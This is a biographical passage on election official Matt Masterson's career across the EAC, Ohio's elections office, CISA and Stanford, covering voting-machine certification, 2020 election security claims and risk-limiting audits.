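# Matt Masterson: a career in election administration, election security and information integrity

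## Voting-machine standards and Ohio elections, 2006–2018

Matt Masterson, an American lawyer and election official, worked on the machines and databases used in voting from 2006 to 2018. He started at the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency that issues voluntary voting-system standards and shares good practice but does not run elections. He then worked for the state of Ohio before returning to the EAC as a commissioner. He later worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Stanford University and Microsoft.

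Masterson joined the staff of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2006, the year he finished law school at the University of Dayton, and spent five years there. News coverage has tended to begin with his work in Ohio. When he lost his seat on the Commission in 2018, VOA introduced him as "a former Ohio state official", an accurate description that omits his time on the staff. The dates below follow his official biography, the EAC's *Former Commissioner Matthew Masterson* (2025).

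| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | EAC staff: special assistant and counsel to the chairman, Paul DeGregorio; later deputy director of the testing and certification programme |
| 2011–2013 | Deputy director of elections, Ohio Secretary of State's office |
| 2013–2014 | Deputy chief of staff and chief information officer, same office |
| From November 2014 | Interim chief of staff, same office |
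| 16 December 2014 – 23 March 2018 | EAC commissioner; chairman from February 2017 to February 2018 |

### How federal certification works

The states set most of the rules for American elections, and more than 8,000 local jurisdictions run them. States and localities also choose the voting machines. The federal government took little part in that choice until the presidential election of 2000, when disputes over Florida's count delayed the result for weeks and investigators found faults in punch-card and lever machines well beyond Florida.

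Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act (HAVA) of 2002, which created the EAC, paid states to replace old equipment and required them to keep computerised statewide voter registration databases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026), some members of Congress doubted that every state would fix its elections unless forced to, while others feared that Washington would take over a state function. They settled on an agency that could give states money and advice but had almost no power to make rules. The president fills its four seats with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders of both parties recommend candidates. At least three commissioners must approve any official action, so two vacancies stop the agency from making policy.

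Certification, the formal approval of a voting system after laboratory testing, runs as follows:

1. An advisory committee under the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps the EAC draft the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), the federal standards for voting machines. Two other advisory boards and the public comment on the draft, and the commissioners vote on it.
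2. NIST evaluates testing laboratories and makes recommendations. The EAC accredits them and can withdraw the accreditation.
3. A manufacturer gives the EAC information about its ownership and policies, agrees to factory visits and undertakes to report malfunctions and certain modifications. An accredited laboratory then tests its system against the guidelines.
4. If the system passes, the EAC certifies it. The agency can later take the certificate away.
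5. Each state decides whether it requires any of this, and may apply an approval process of its own before election offices buy the machines and train people to use them.

The last step makes the standards less voluntary than their name suggests, because by July 2025, 41 states had written some part of the federal programme into their own laws or regulations. In *a key federal election agency is still at work* (Stella, 2026), Ben Adida, executive director of the voting-machine maker VotingWorks, said that a federal certificate let his organisation offer its system in nearly every state, up from only a handful.

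Masterson's staff job covered the first two steps. A biography from that period, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Matthew V. Masterson*, lists the next version of the guidelines as his main responsibility. He worked with the advisory committee and NIST on the committee's recommendations, then took charge of the EAC's own draft and the review process. He also managed laboratory accreditation day to day and was responsible for creating the programme's laboratory manual. In *Statement by Mr. Matthew Masterson, Nominee for Commissioner* (Masterson, 2014), he called the certification programme "the first of its kind". It was the first federal programme, but the National Association of State Election Directors had already run its own testing scheme, using standards that the Federal Election Commission issued in 1990 and 2002.

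The federal programme came late for the purchases it was supposed to guide. States that took HAVA money to replace punch-card and lever machines originally had until November 2004 to do so, with extensions available. The EAC adopted VVSG 1.0 only in December 2005 and certified the first system to it in February 2009. States that met the early deadlines therefore bought machines before the EAC had certified any to its own guidelines. The EAC did not adopt the next version, Masterson's main task, while he was on the staff. It lost its quorum in December 2010, and he left for Ohio the following year.

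### Ohio, 2011–2014

In Ohio Masterson worked for Jon Husted, the Republican secretary of state, whose office oversees the state's elections. His duties included running the office's work on approving voting systems and acting as liaison to the Ohio Board of Voting Machine Examiners. He had helped write federal requirements for voting systems, and now he dealt with the results from the buyer's side.

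The rest of his job mostly involved voter records and services. Masterson told the Senate in 2014 that he had helped to introduce an online change-of-address system for voters, a data-sharing programme with the Ohio Bureau of Motor Vehicles and easier tools for finding voting information. He said these had made voting more accessible and Ohio "a national leader", but gave no figures on use or savings. According to his official biography, he also led the state's effort to develop online voter registration and online ballot delivery for military and overseas voters. It is unclear from the biography how far either project had got when he left.

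He stayed involved in national standards throughout. He sat on the executive board of the state election directors' association and on the EAC's technical guidelines committee, and he testified about ageing equipment before the presidential commission that reviewed election administration after 2012.

### The 2014 Senate hearing

President Obama nominated Masterson to the EAC on the recommendation of the Republican House Speaker, John Boehner. By then the agency had lacked a quorum for more than three years and had had no commissioners since December 2011. The vacancies were partly deliberate, as some Republicans in Congress wanted to close the agency, House appropriators repeatedly proposed cutting or ending its funding, and the Senate had stopped confirming nominees. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states, had also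 called for abolishing the agency.

The nomination hearing took place on 10 September 2014 and lasted half an hour. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's transcript, *Nominations of Matthew Masterson and Christy McCormick* (2014), lists Angus King of Maine as the only senator present. King said that voters in his home town mark a paper ballot before a machine reads it, so something tangible remains if all else fails. He asked how the public could trust voting technology when people kept hearing about hackers breaking into retailers such as Home Depot and Target.

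Masterson replied that election officials constantly struggled with this balance and had found ways to assure voters, including paper ballots and post-election audits. King then asked whether the country was moving towards paperless voting. Masterson did not answer yes or no. He said that some jurisdictions already had paperless machines while others insisted on paper, and that the deciding factor was "what the voters expect in order to have confidence in the process". Voters in Georgia had accepted touch screens, while voters in Maine expected a paper ballot. He saw the EAC's role as sharing good practices for whichever system a jurisdiction had chosen.

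This is a weak answer to King's question. Voters can trust a machine whose count nobody can check, but their trust doesn't help if the software fails. King returned to the point with a hypothetical district that had 8,000 people and reported 10,250 votes, and urged Masterson to keep "verifiability and confidence" in mind alongside efficiency. Masterson agreed. The job he was seeking, though, carried no power to impose paper records on Georgia or anyone else. The federal standard at the time, VVSG 1.0, encouraged a paper record that voters could verify but did not require one, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* (2025).

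Masterson said the first priority would be updating the voting-system standards, which had gone without a substantial update for a long time. Most voting systems in the country were ten or more years old and close to the end of their life.

### Commissioner and chairman

The Senate confirmed Masterson by unanimous consent on 16 December 2014, along with McCormick, recommended by Republicans, and Thomas Hicks, recommended by Democrats. They took office in January 2015. The fourth seat stayed empty throughout Masterson's term. Official decisions required three votes, so any one of the three members could block them.

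The EAC moved quickly on the guidelines, adopting VVSG 1.1 in 2015, their first update in nearly ten years. Under the three-vote rule, Masterson must have been among those who approved it. Some accounts overlook this version. Stella, for example, calls VVSG 2.0 the first update since 2005.

Version 2.0 was a much larger revision, and Masterson saw only its first stages as a commissioner. The technical committee chose the name in September 2016 and settled the scope in February 2017, when it also adopted 17 core functions that a voting system should perform. The EAC expected at the time to finish by 2018, but its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* gives 10 February 2021 as the day the commissioners adopted the new version, almost three years after Masterson had left.

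The new guidelines are firmer on King's question than Masterson was. They require every system to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the vote. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement with paper ballots that officials can audit. Georgia or any other state may still use systems that don't meet the guidelines, which bind only manufacturers that seek certification and states that require it.

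Machines have been slow to pass the new tests. The EAC accredited the first laboratory for version 2.0 in November 2022 and stopped taking new systems under the older versions a year later, though machines with older certificates may stay in use. On 7 July 2025, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 became the first system to pass. By October 2026 the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four that had passed, at least two of them releases of Verity Vanguard. In September 2026 VotingWorks (2026) announced that its system had been certified to version 2.0, the first such certification for an open-source system, whose code anyone can inspect.

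The guidelines cannot change for now. On 9 July 2026, President Trump dismissed the EAC's two Democratic commissioners and allowed the one remaining Republican to resign (Huseman, 2026, *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*). According to a list the agency issued the next month, staff may keep certifying systems under authority that earlier commissioners delegated to them, but they may not adopt new guidelines or accredit a new laboratory (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026). An executive order of March 2025 had told the agency to amend version 2.0 to require voter-verifiable paper ballots and restrict the use of barcodes for recording votes. EAC staff drafted the amendment, but no commissioners are left to vote on it.

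Masterson spent much of his time on the people who operate the machines. In April 2016 he travelled to South Carolina to help teach local officials a class on information technology. His posts in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Former Commissioner Matthew Masterson* archive describe this and other activities, covering access for voters with disabilities, voting in languages other than English and, as the 2016 election approached, security. His colleagues elected him chairman on 24 February 2017. The commission's *Masterson Named New EAC Chairman* (2017) lists three concerns for his year in the post: ageing equipment, access for voters who face obstacles, and state officials' confusion about how the Department of Homeland Security's January 2017 designation of election systems as critical infrastructure would affect their daily work.

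That year Masterson, a Republican appointee, also contradicted President Trump, who had claimed without evidence that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. In an interview with the Center for Public Integrity, which Talking Points Memo reported, Masterson said that state officials who had looked into fraud found that it happens and should lead to prosecution, but that "It's not widespread. It's not an epidemic." He also dismissed concerns about voter suppression, saying that when his office in Ohio had looked into it, it was "virtually non-existent", and that voting was easier than ever in the vast majority of jurisdictions. His claim about suppression deserves more caution than his claim about fraud, because several lawsuits had accused Husted of disenfranchising voters through cuts to early voting, purges of the rolls and strict rules on provisional ballots, and Masterson was vouching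 for an office in which he had held senior posts.

### The 2018 decision not to renominate him

Masterson's term expired in December 2017, three years after his confirmation. It was probably short because HAVA sets staggered four-year terms, and a replacement serves only the remainder of an unfinished one. He could have served a second term. The Speaker of the House recommends a candidate for the seat and the president makes the nomination. By then, Paul Ryan had succeeded Boehner as Speaker.

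In a February 2018 story carried by NDTV, Reuters reported that Ryan and the White House were replacing Masterson. Ryan's spokeswoman, AshLee Strong, confirmed Ryan's role. She said Ryan's office was "going in a different direction" and generally chose its own people. She told Talking Points Memo, for its article *Ryan's Move To Replace Election Commissioner Worries State Officials*, that the Reuters story was "sensationalized" and the change fairly routine. She gave no reason related to Masterson's work. The evidence of the White House's involvement is weaker, because Reuters relied on unnamed sources and the White House did not answer Talking Points Memo's questions.

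Strong reasonably described this as routine, since commissioners often serve a single term, particularly after a change of party leader. Some coverage also made the event sound more abrupt than it was by describing it as the removal of the agency's head. The chairmanship lasts one year, and Masterson handed it to Hicks on schedule on 24 February and stayed on as a commissioner.

The timing still alarmed state officials. US intelligence leaders were warning that Russia would try to interfere in that year's midterm elections, and Masterson had become the person who helped state election offices and Homeland Security understand each other. Wayne Williams, Colorado's Republican secretary of state, said the department had understood little about how elections worked when it first got involved, and called Masterson "a great advocate for the states and local components". Nellie Gorbea, Rhode Island's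 Democratic secretary of state, said she had never heard a negative story about him from either side. Denise Merrill, Connecticut's Democratic secretary of the state, blamed both Trump and Ryan in her *Statement on Ouster of Matt Masterson from the EAC* (2018) and called the news "frankly alarming".

In interviews, the same officials did not allege a plot. Merrill said she worried less about a scheme than about whether Masterson's successor would be as non-partisan. That successor was Donald Palmer, whom Ryan recommended and Trump nominated later in 2018. Masterson could legally have stayed until Palmer took over, but he left on 23 March. His departure reduced the Commission to two members, and it lacked a quorum until February 2019, when Palmer took office with Benjamin Hovland, who had been a Senate committee lawyer at Masterson's hearing.

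Vermont's secretary of state, Jim Condos, accepted that the choice was Ryan's to make. He also said the EAC had become more valuable to the states. As recently as 2015, the National Association of Secretaries of State had voted again to call for closing the commission.

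## Defending the 2018 and 2020 elections at CISA

In the spring of 2018 Masterson went straight from the EAC to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to become a senior cybersecurity adviser in the directorate that became CISA that November. The department had spent more than a year trying to win over state election officials, many of whom were still angry about how it had handled Russian hacking in 2016.

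### The warnings of 2016

In the summer of 2016, hackers working for the Russian government scanned state election systems for weaknesses and took data from Illinois's voter registration database. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), investigators saw no evidence that anyone changed votes or manipulated voting machines, though their insight into this was limited. DHS first counted 21 states as targets, but later intelligence suggested that the hackers had targeted all 50.

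The federal government's warnings in 2016 gave the states little reason to act. On 15 August, Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, told state election officials on a conference call that he knew of no specific or credible threat to the election system. Illinois had discovered its breach a month earlier, though Johnson later said he did not recall the department knowing about it at the time. Three days after the call, the FBI sent the states' technical staff a list of suspect internet addresses without mentioning Russia. The staff saw these as a few more addresses among the thousands that constantly probed their networks, and very few state IT directors told the officials who ran elections about the list.

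Many of those officials learned from the press or a June 2017 Senate hearing that Russia was responsible. Some had assumed that their states were not among the 21 and had said so in press releases. DHS gave a more favourable account of its efforts, noting that it had held three calls with the states before the election and that all but one state had accepted at least a scan of its systems. Both accounts can be true, because a state could accept a scan without its election officials knowing who was attacking them.

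Federal officials also feared that loud public warnings would persuade voters that the system was insecure, which would help Russia, so they said little. They had little help to offer anyway, because the White House found only four or five DHS teams to send to the states.

### What the critical infrastructure designation allows

On 6 January 2017, two weeks before leaving office, Johnson designated election systems as critical infrastructure, the legal category for systems whose failure would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. That category already included dams and power grids. The designation covers polling places, storage sites, voter registration databases, voting machines and the systems that count and report votes, but not political campaigns.

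The Congressional Research Service's *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2019) describes the effects of the designation. Election offices that asked DHS for help got higher priority. The department could set up formal councils with state officials and manufacturers, and include them in sensitive planning discussions. The Treasury gained firmer grounds to sanction foreigners who attacked election systems. The systems also came under a non-binding United Nations report that says countries should not damage each other's critical infrastructure.

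DHS gained no power to regulate elections. Johnson (2017) ruled out any federal "takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion" in *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* and said that help would go only to those who requested it. The designation gave the federal government no way to stop a county from ignoring its warnings, refusing its scans or keeping paperless voting machines.

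State officials were unconvinced, and the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2017) called the decision "legally and historically unprecedented". When the Senate committee interviewed states about a year later, some had come to support the designation, but others still suspected it was a first step towards federal control. DHS's early follow-up had not helped. One state complained that the DHS staff assigned to it knew nothing about the state and admitted to reading from a spreadsheet.

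The programme could not compel anyone, so it needed staff whom state officials trusted. Christopher Krebs, who then ran the directorate and later became CISA's first director, said this was why he hired Masterson. In CyberScoop's *Matthew Masterson joins NPPD as senior cybersecurity adviser*, Krebs credited him with "bridging gaps between federal, state, and local governments". Others had already begun to improve relations with the states when Masterson joined, and several states told the Senate committee in early 2018 that the department was learning quickly. Masterson went on to lead CISA's election security work through the 2020 election.

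### A voluntary system and its numbers

The Government Coordinating Council brought together DHS, the EAC and officials from 24 state and local governments to agree on goals and plans. Companies and non-profits that supplied voting machines and other election services ran their own Sector Coordinating Council. The EI-ISAC distributed warnings. The non-profit Center for Internet Security operated it with CISA funding, and it kept staff in CISA's operations centre.

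Masterson's October 2019 written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, *Securing America's Elections Part II*, described the main services and how many offices used them.

| Service | How it worked | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Threat alerts | EI-ISAC sent election offices warnings about threats and software weaknesses | 50 states and more than 2,000 local and territorial offices |
| Vulnerability scans | CISA checked internet-facing systems remotely and sent a weekly report with recommended fixes | 37 states, 145 local partners, one territory and 10 private companies or organisations |
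| "Albert" sensors | Devices on an office's network looked for signs of specific threats, using intelligence from DHS | 50 states, 110 localities and two territories |
| "Tabletop the Vote" exercises | Officials talked through a simulated crisis and compared their response plans | 44 states in August 2018; 47 states in June 2019 |

The exercises brought state officials together with the FBI, intelligence agencies and manufacturers. The 2019 exercises simulated tampering with voter registrations, equipment failures and false stories spread through news and social media. CISA also offered deeper on-site assessments and help after an attack. DHS arranged security clearances so that senior state officials could see classified intelligence.

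The table shows how many offices took part, but Masterson gave Congress no figures on how many of the faults listed in the weekly scan reports were fixed. At the local level, the alerts reached only about a quarter of the roughly 8,000 jurisdictions, and the scans fewer than 2%. This gap matters less for voter registration, because states keep central databases, but counties run most of the equipment that voters use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Election Infrastructure Subsector* found that observers gave "mixed assessments" of how well the voluntary approach worked overall.

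DHS and the Justice Department found no evidence that foreign activity had materially affected the security of election systems in the 2018 midterms. This reassuring finding is the closest thing to evidence that CISA's work succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the agency's services stopped an attack or whether nobody made a serious attempt.

In 2016, federal agencies notified only the victim of a cyberattack, so a county might learn of a breach when the state's chief election official did not. Masterson (2021) told the Senate in *Emerging Threats to Election Administration* that the FBI and CISA had since begun to notify the chief state official as well. Reporting incidents to federal and state officials was still voluntary. Masterson said that local offices and companies reported most possible incidents in 2018 and 2020 but withheld some from both levels of government, and he asked Congress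 to make reporting compulsory.

During the 2018 midterms, CISA staff also passed election officials' reports of disinformation to social media companies, a practice that later became the subject of a political and legal dispute. In 2019 the agency ran a campaign called #WarOnPineapple, which used the argument over pineapple on pizza to show how foreign influence operations exploit divisive subjects.

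### The 2020 election

Election offices had prepared for hackers and then, in 2020, had to run a presidential election during a pandemic, which Masterson later said brought the system and its staff "to the brink". Many changed their voting procedures at short notice. The FBI and CISA warned the public that foreign adversaries would use social media posts about these changes to undermine confidence in the results. In 2016, officials had debated whether to issue such warnings publicly.

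In October 2020, Iranian operatives sent threatening emails to voters while posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. They also used hacked voter information to suggest that election systems were insecure. The director of national intelligence and the FBI announced the operation on the evening of 21 October. The next day, members of the Government Coordinating Council's executive committee issued a joint response that called the announcement a reminder to remain steadfast in protecting the election (Election Assistance Commission, 2020). In 2016, many state officials had waited until the following summer to learn which country was scanning their systems.

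CISA also set up Rumor Control, a web page that listed and corrected false claims about the election. After election day, the agency was publicly contradicting President Trump, the most prominent person making such claims. He said without evidence that widespread fraud had cost him the election.

On 12 November 2020 the two councils' executive committees issued a statement that brought CISA wide public attention. NASS's *Joint Statement from Elections Infrastructure Government Coordinating Council* (2020) opens by calling the election "the most secure in American history". The signatories said they had no evidence that any voting system had deleted, lost or changed votes, or had been "in any way compromised".

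These words had ten signatories, although people often attribute them to Krebs or to CISA alone. Only one signatory, assistant director Bob Kolasky, worked for the agency, and neither Krebs nor Masterson signed. Four others represented the EAC and state and local election officials. The remaining five came from the industry council and included representatives of three voting-machine manufacturers, who had an interest in declaring the machines sound.

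Trump fired Krebs later that month. Krebs's deputy, Matthew Travis, and another senior official, Bryan Ware, resigned at the White House's request. The Hill's *Top election security official to leave federal cybersecurity agency* (2020) links all three departures to the joint statement and Rumor Control. It does not include Masterson among the officials the White House forced out. He told reporters in December that he was leaving for a job outside government, and his last day was 18 December.

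Masterson planned to continue studying disinformation at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researched abuse of the internet, according to HSToday's *CISA Election Security Expert Matt Masterson Announces Move to Academia* (2020). Krebs had already told CBS's *60 Minutes* that domestic disinformation was a greater risk to the 2020 election than foreign disinformation, according to CBS News' *Ousted Trump cybersecurity director debunks 2020 election rumors* (2020). Masterson took the same view in his 2021 testimony.

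### Was it the most secure election in American history?

The best evidence for the claim is the increased use of paper ballots. About 95% of votes in 2020 were cast on auditable paper ballots, compared with just over 85% in 2016, and Masterson told the Senate that no security improvement had mattered more. If software miscounts a paper ballot, people can still count it correctly. The joint statement said that every state with a close presidential result had a paper record of each vote.

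In 2014, Masterson had cited Georgia as an example of touch-screen voting. Because the state had paper ballots by 2020, officials were able to check the result by counting all of its roughly five million presidential ballots by hand. The count confirmed the winner, which is evidence against the claim that hacked machines decided the result there. In Maricopa County, Arizona, bipartisan boards carried out the hand audit that state law requires, and it also supported the machine count.

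The statement's claim that the 2020 election was the most secure "in American history" went further than this evidence. Its signatories issued it nine days after the election, while officials were still checking the results and before Georgia had finished its hand count. They also offered no way to compare 2020 with earlier elections. Federal agencies had barely monitored election networks before 2016, so nobody can say how many intrusions went unnoticed in 2004, for example. Still, 2020 was probably safer than other recent elections, because more votes had paper records and monitoring had improved.

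The finding of "no evidence" of compromise also depended on how thoroughly people had looked. CISA relied on offices to report incidents, and some did not. The phrase applied only to voting systems, whereas the Iranian operation that autumn had used hacked voter information. Paper ballots make it possible to check a count, but someone has to do the check, and officials have to keep a reliable record of where the ballots have been. A recount can show that officials counted the ballots correctly, but not that everyone who cast one was eligible. Many of Trump's fraud claims were about eligibility, which has to be checked with other evidence.

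The signatories also cited EAC certification as a reason for confidence. Certification added little assurance, since every federally certified machine in use had met standards written in 2015 or earlier.

Trump's own objection was much broader. His April 2025 White House memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, accused Krebs of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen" and of dismissing serious vulnerabilities in voting machines. Voting machines do have vulnerabilities, and the joint statement would have been better if it had mentioned them. But their existence is not evidence that anyone exploited them, and the memorandum does not identify a single altered count.

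Masterson chose more careful wording in 2021, when he told the Senate that no significant cyber event had prevented people from voting or affected the tally in the election. The hand counts and incident reports support that claim, which does not compare the election with others in American history.

### Federal support in 2025 and 2026

In the April 2025 memorandum, Trump also ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's security clearance and suspend clearances at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne, as The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025) reported. He told the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to examine Krebs's conduct in office and everything CISA had done over the previous six years, looking for censorship. That period includes the 2020 election and most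 of Masterson's time at the agency, though the memorandum does not name him. The administration does not appear to have published any findings.

By then, much of CISA's election work was already being dismantled. *Election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that CISA lost about 1,000 employees and that $10 million was cut from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which served state and local election officials. CISA was largely absent from the 2025 elections, and it has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could lead to 900 more layoffs.

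The administration partly changed course in the summer of 2026. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised an election security plan by mid-August, and CISA released it on 24 September, 40 days before the midterms. Its 13 pages cover software weaknesses, attacks on registration databases, insider threats and bomb threats, but mention no specific plans by Russia, Iran or China for 2026. CISA also wrote that DHS had "consistently supported" its services to election officials, which many of those officials dispute.

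Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA no longer offered them live tabletop exercises or penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private companies to run the tests. Maine's Shenna Bellows called communication with CISA "sporadic and irregular, to say the least", and wanted the intelligence briefings on foreign threats to resume.

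The named officials who complained were Democrats. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said that CISA had continued free security reviews of his state's public websites throughout, though he agreed that it had cut back. His office had filled some gaps by hiring a departing CISA election adviser, which small offices are less able to do. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day, but officials said the staffing cuts had left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

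CISA will find it harder to regain states' trust than to replace its lost funding. *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* (Mannix and Clark, 2026) reported that political appointees at DHS had asked CISA in 2025 to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and pass the findings to the White House. CISA did not do so. This account relies on two unnamed former officials, but some state authorities told the reporters that they no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with CISA. The voluntary system depends on that information because the federal government cannot monitor most election networks itself and needs the people who run them to report what they find.

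CISA ran a war room for every federal election from 2018 to 2024 to exchange information with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 midterms, the New York Times reported that the agency would be "largely absent" this time (excerpted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). CNN, which had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts that week, reported that US intelligence was tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian attempts to influence voters, but that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

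## Stanford, 2021: threats to election officials and the dispute over contact with platforms

Masterson spent 2021 as a non-resident fellow at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research and teaching programme that Stanford University set up in 2019 to study the misuse of the internet, especially social media. His main project was interviewing the people who had run and protected the 2020 election.

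The interviews took months and became an oral history called *The Guardians of Democracy*. According to KSJD's *How insights from 2020's election officials could help safeguard future elections* (2021), the transcript of an NPR broadcast, Masterson spoke to Krebs, his former boss at CISA, and more than a dozen other officials. They included Frank LaRose, Ohio's Republican secretary of state, and Katie Hobbs, his Democratic counterpart in Arizona. Masterson asked whether the country had seen a peaceful transfer of power. Clips in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Peaceful Transition of Power* show that some said it had, while Hobbs and Krebs were more ambivalent.

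### Three threats

On 14 October 2021, Masterson, Zaheer and colleagues published *Zero Trust*, in which they used the interviews to describe three threats to future elections. Masterson's four co-authors were Stanford students and recent graduates.

Widespread distrust and threats of violence were making election officials' jobs harder and driving experienced people out. Presenting small glitches and quickly corrected mistakes as parts of one conspiracy was now a tested method of discrediting a result. Irregular funding had also left many local offices with old computers and too few technical staff, making them easy targets for ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

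Masterson had already described the second threat to state election directors. The National Memo's *Study* quotes him on how separate false claims merged into "one large lie to try to undermine confidence in the election".

The interviews are good evidence of what these officials went through, but only weakly indicate how common it was. The paper does not give the number of interviewees or explain how the team chose them. Krebs had hired Masterson at CISA, and LaRose ran the office where Masterson used to work. Election officials also stand to gain from the additional money and federal help the paper recommends. Masterson and his co-authors also drew on outside research and news reports about threats, and asked the Justice Department to publish counts of complaints, credible threats and prosecutions after each federal election.

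### The 11 recommendations

1. Fund elections consistently at every level of government.
2. Prepare the public for false claims in advance, and coordinate the groups that respond to them.
3. Help state and local officials answer false claims.
4. Teach the public what election officials do.
5. Audit paper ballots before certifying results.
6. Restructure the EAC and make CISA the technical lead on elections.
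7. Expand the services that CISA and the EI-ISAC offer to local offices.
8. Require election offices and companies to report cyber incidents to CISA and the FBI.
9. Set minimum security practices for election offices and their suppliers.
10. Move more election computer systems from counties to states.
11. Support good-faith research into security flaws.

Under the funding plan, each level of government would pay for its share of the ballot. If a ballot listed one race each for Congress, the state house, mayor and county commissioner, then the federal, state, city and county governments would each pay for one race. Congress would pay through a fund at the EAC, and states would have to pass most of the money to local offices. Masterson and colleagues argued that HAVA's large one-off grants had encouraged rushed purchases. Some states had bought voter registration databases without competitive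 bidding, then had to upgrade or rebuild them within years.

The plan would make federal money more predictable. Most of it would still arrive in even-numbered years, when federal races are on the ballot, but offices must pay technical staff every year. Congress has not adopted the plan. Federal election security grants fell from $75 million in 2023 to $55 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025.

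Masterson had been a commissioner of the EAC for three years, and he and his co-authors called it "a poorly structured agency". They blamed its failures mainly on commissioners who could not put partisan interests aside. They wanted to abolish the commissioners' posts and put an executive director in charge. A board with equal numbers from each party, drawn from the EAC's three advisory boards, would hire the director and could dismiss them. CISA would take over voting-system certification because it had more technical expertise, and the EAC would continue to distribute grants, collect data and share good practice.

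One objection is that CISA belongs to a department whose head answers to the president, while Congress designed the EAC as an independent agency that neither party could control alone. The objection looks stronger after the 2025 cuts at CISA and the reported request that it secretly hack a voting machine. But the EAC's structure did not stop Trump from dismissing its Democratic commissioners. Congress has made neither change, so no board has replaced the departed commissioners.

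The argument for requiring incident reports was that CISA and the FBI could not help with attacks they didn't know about, or warn other offices. Congress partly met this aim in March 2022 with a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. The requirement depends on a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in 2024 but did not finish by its October 2025 deadline.

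"Inoculation", also called pre-bunking, means warning people about a false claim or a misleading tactic before they meet it, so that they recognise it. A county might explain in September why postal votes will change the totals after election night. Experiments suggest that inoculation helps people spot manipulation, although the effect fades. It works best when people trust whoever gives the warning, so Masterson and his co-authors urged local officials to build an online following well before an election. They also proposed a centre at CISA to coordinate federal work on false information. The FBI and CISA issued advance warnings in 2024, including one about false claims that hackers had stolen voter data. But the centre was never created, and CISA abandoned its work on false information in 2025.

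Other proposals have had mixed results. Colorado, Maine and Oregon passed laws in 2022 to protect election workers. That year, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The EAC stopped accepting new systems under older versions of the voting-machine standards more than three years before the paper's target of January 2027. The EI-ISAC, which Masterson wanted to expand, lost its CISA funding in 2025.

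When Masterson testified to the Senate 12 days after publication, he repeated the proposals on funding, physical safety, audits, incident reports and minimum security practices. He left out inoculation and the restructuring of the EAC.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Masterson and his co-authors considered risk-limiting audits the most effective way to check a count. In a ballot-comparison audit, the most efficient type, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it. If the ballots and records keep matching, officials can stop early. If they find discrepancies, they draw more ballots and may have to count them all by hand. With a 5% risk limit, the audit has at most a 5% chance of missing a wrong outcome.

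The sample can be small because it takes many misread ballots to produce a wrong winner. One misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the machine counts a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. A false 10-point lead therefore requires errors on at least 5% of ballots. If that many were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 ballots without finding an error would be just under 5%.

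The standard formula, from the statistician Philip Stark, gives a slightly larger sample so that a few harmless errors don't force officials to draw many more ballots. If the audit finds no discrepancies:

sample size = 2 × 1.03905 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin

Here the margin is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. With a 5% risk limit, the numerator is about 6.23, so a 10-point lead (0.10) requires 63 ballots and a one-point lead (0.01) requires 623.

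| Winner's lead | Ballot-comparison audit | Ballot-polling audit, on average | Fixed 2% of a million ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | about 600 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 623 | about 60,000 | 20,000 |

A comparison audit needs machines that record each ballot in a way officials can match to the paper. Offices without such machines can run a ballot-polling audit, which looks only at the votes on a random sample of paper ballots. In a close race, this can take more work than checking a fixed 2%, so Masterson and his co-authors were right to claim only that risk-limiting audits often need fewer ballots. Their more important advantage is that the sample grows as the race gets closer, whereas a fixed 2% audit in a county with 2,000 ballots checks 40 however close the result.

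Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and Pennsylvania began running them statewide in 2022.

### How CISA relayed reports to the platforms

The inoculation proposal came from an already controversial part of Masterson's field. In 2019, he told the House Judiciary Committee that when CISA staff passed election officials' reports of disinformation to social media companies, the companies decided what to do "based on their terms of service".

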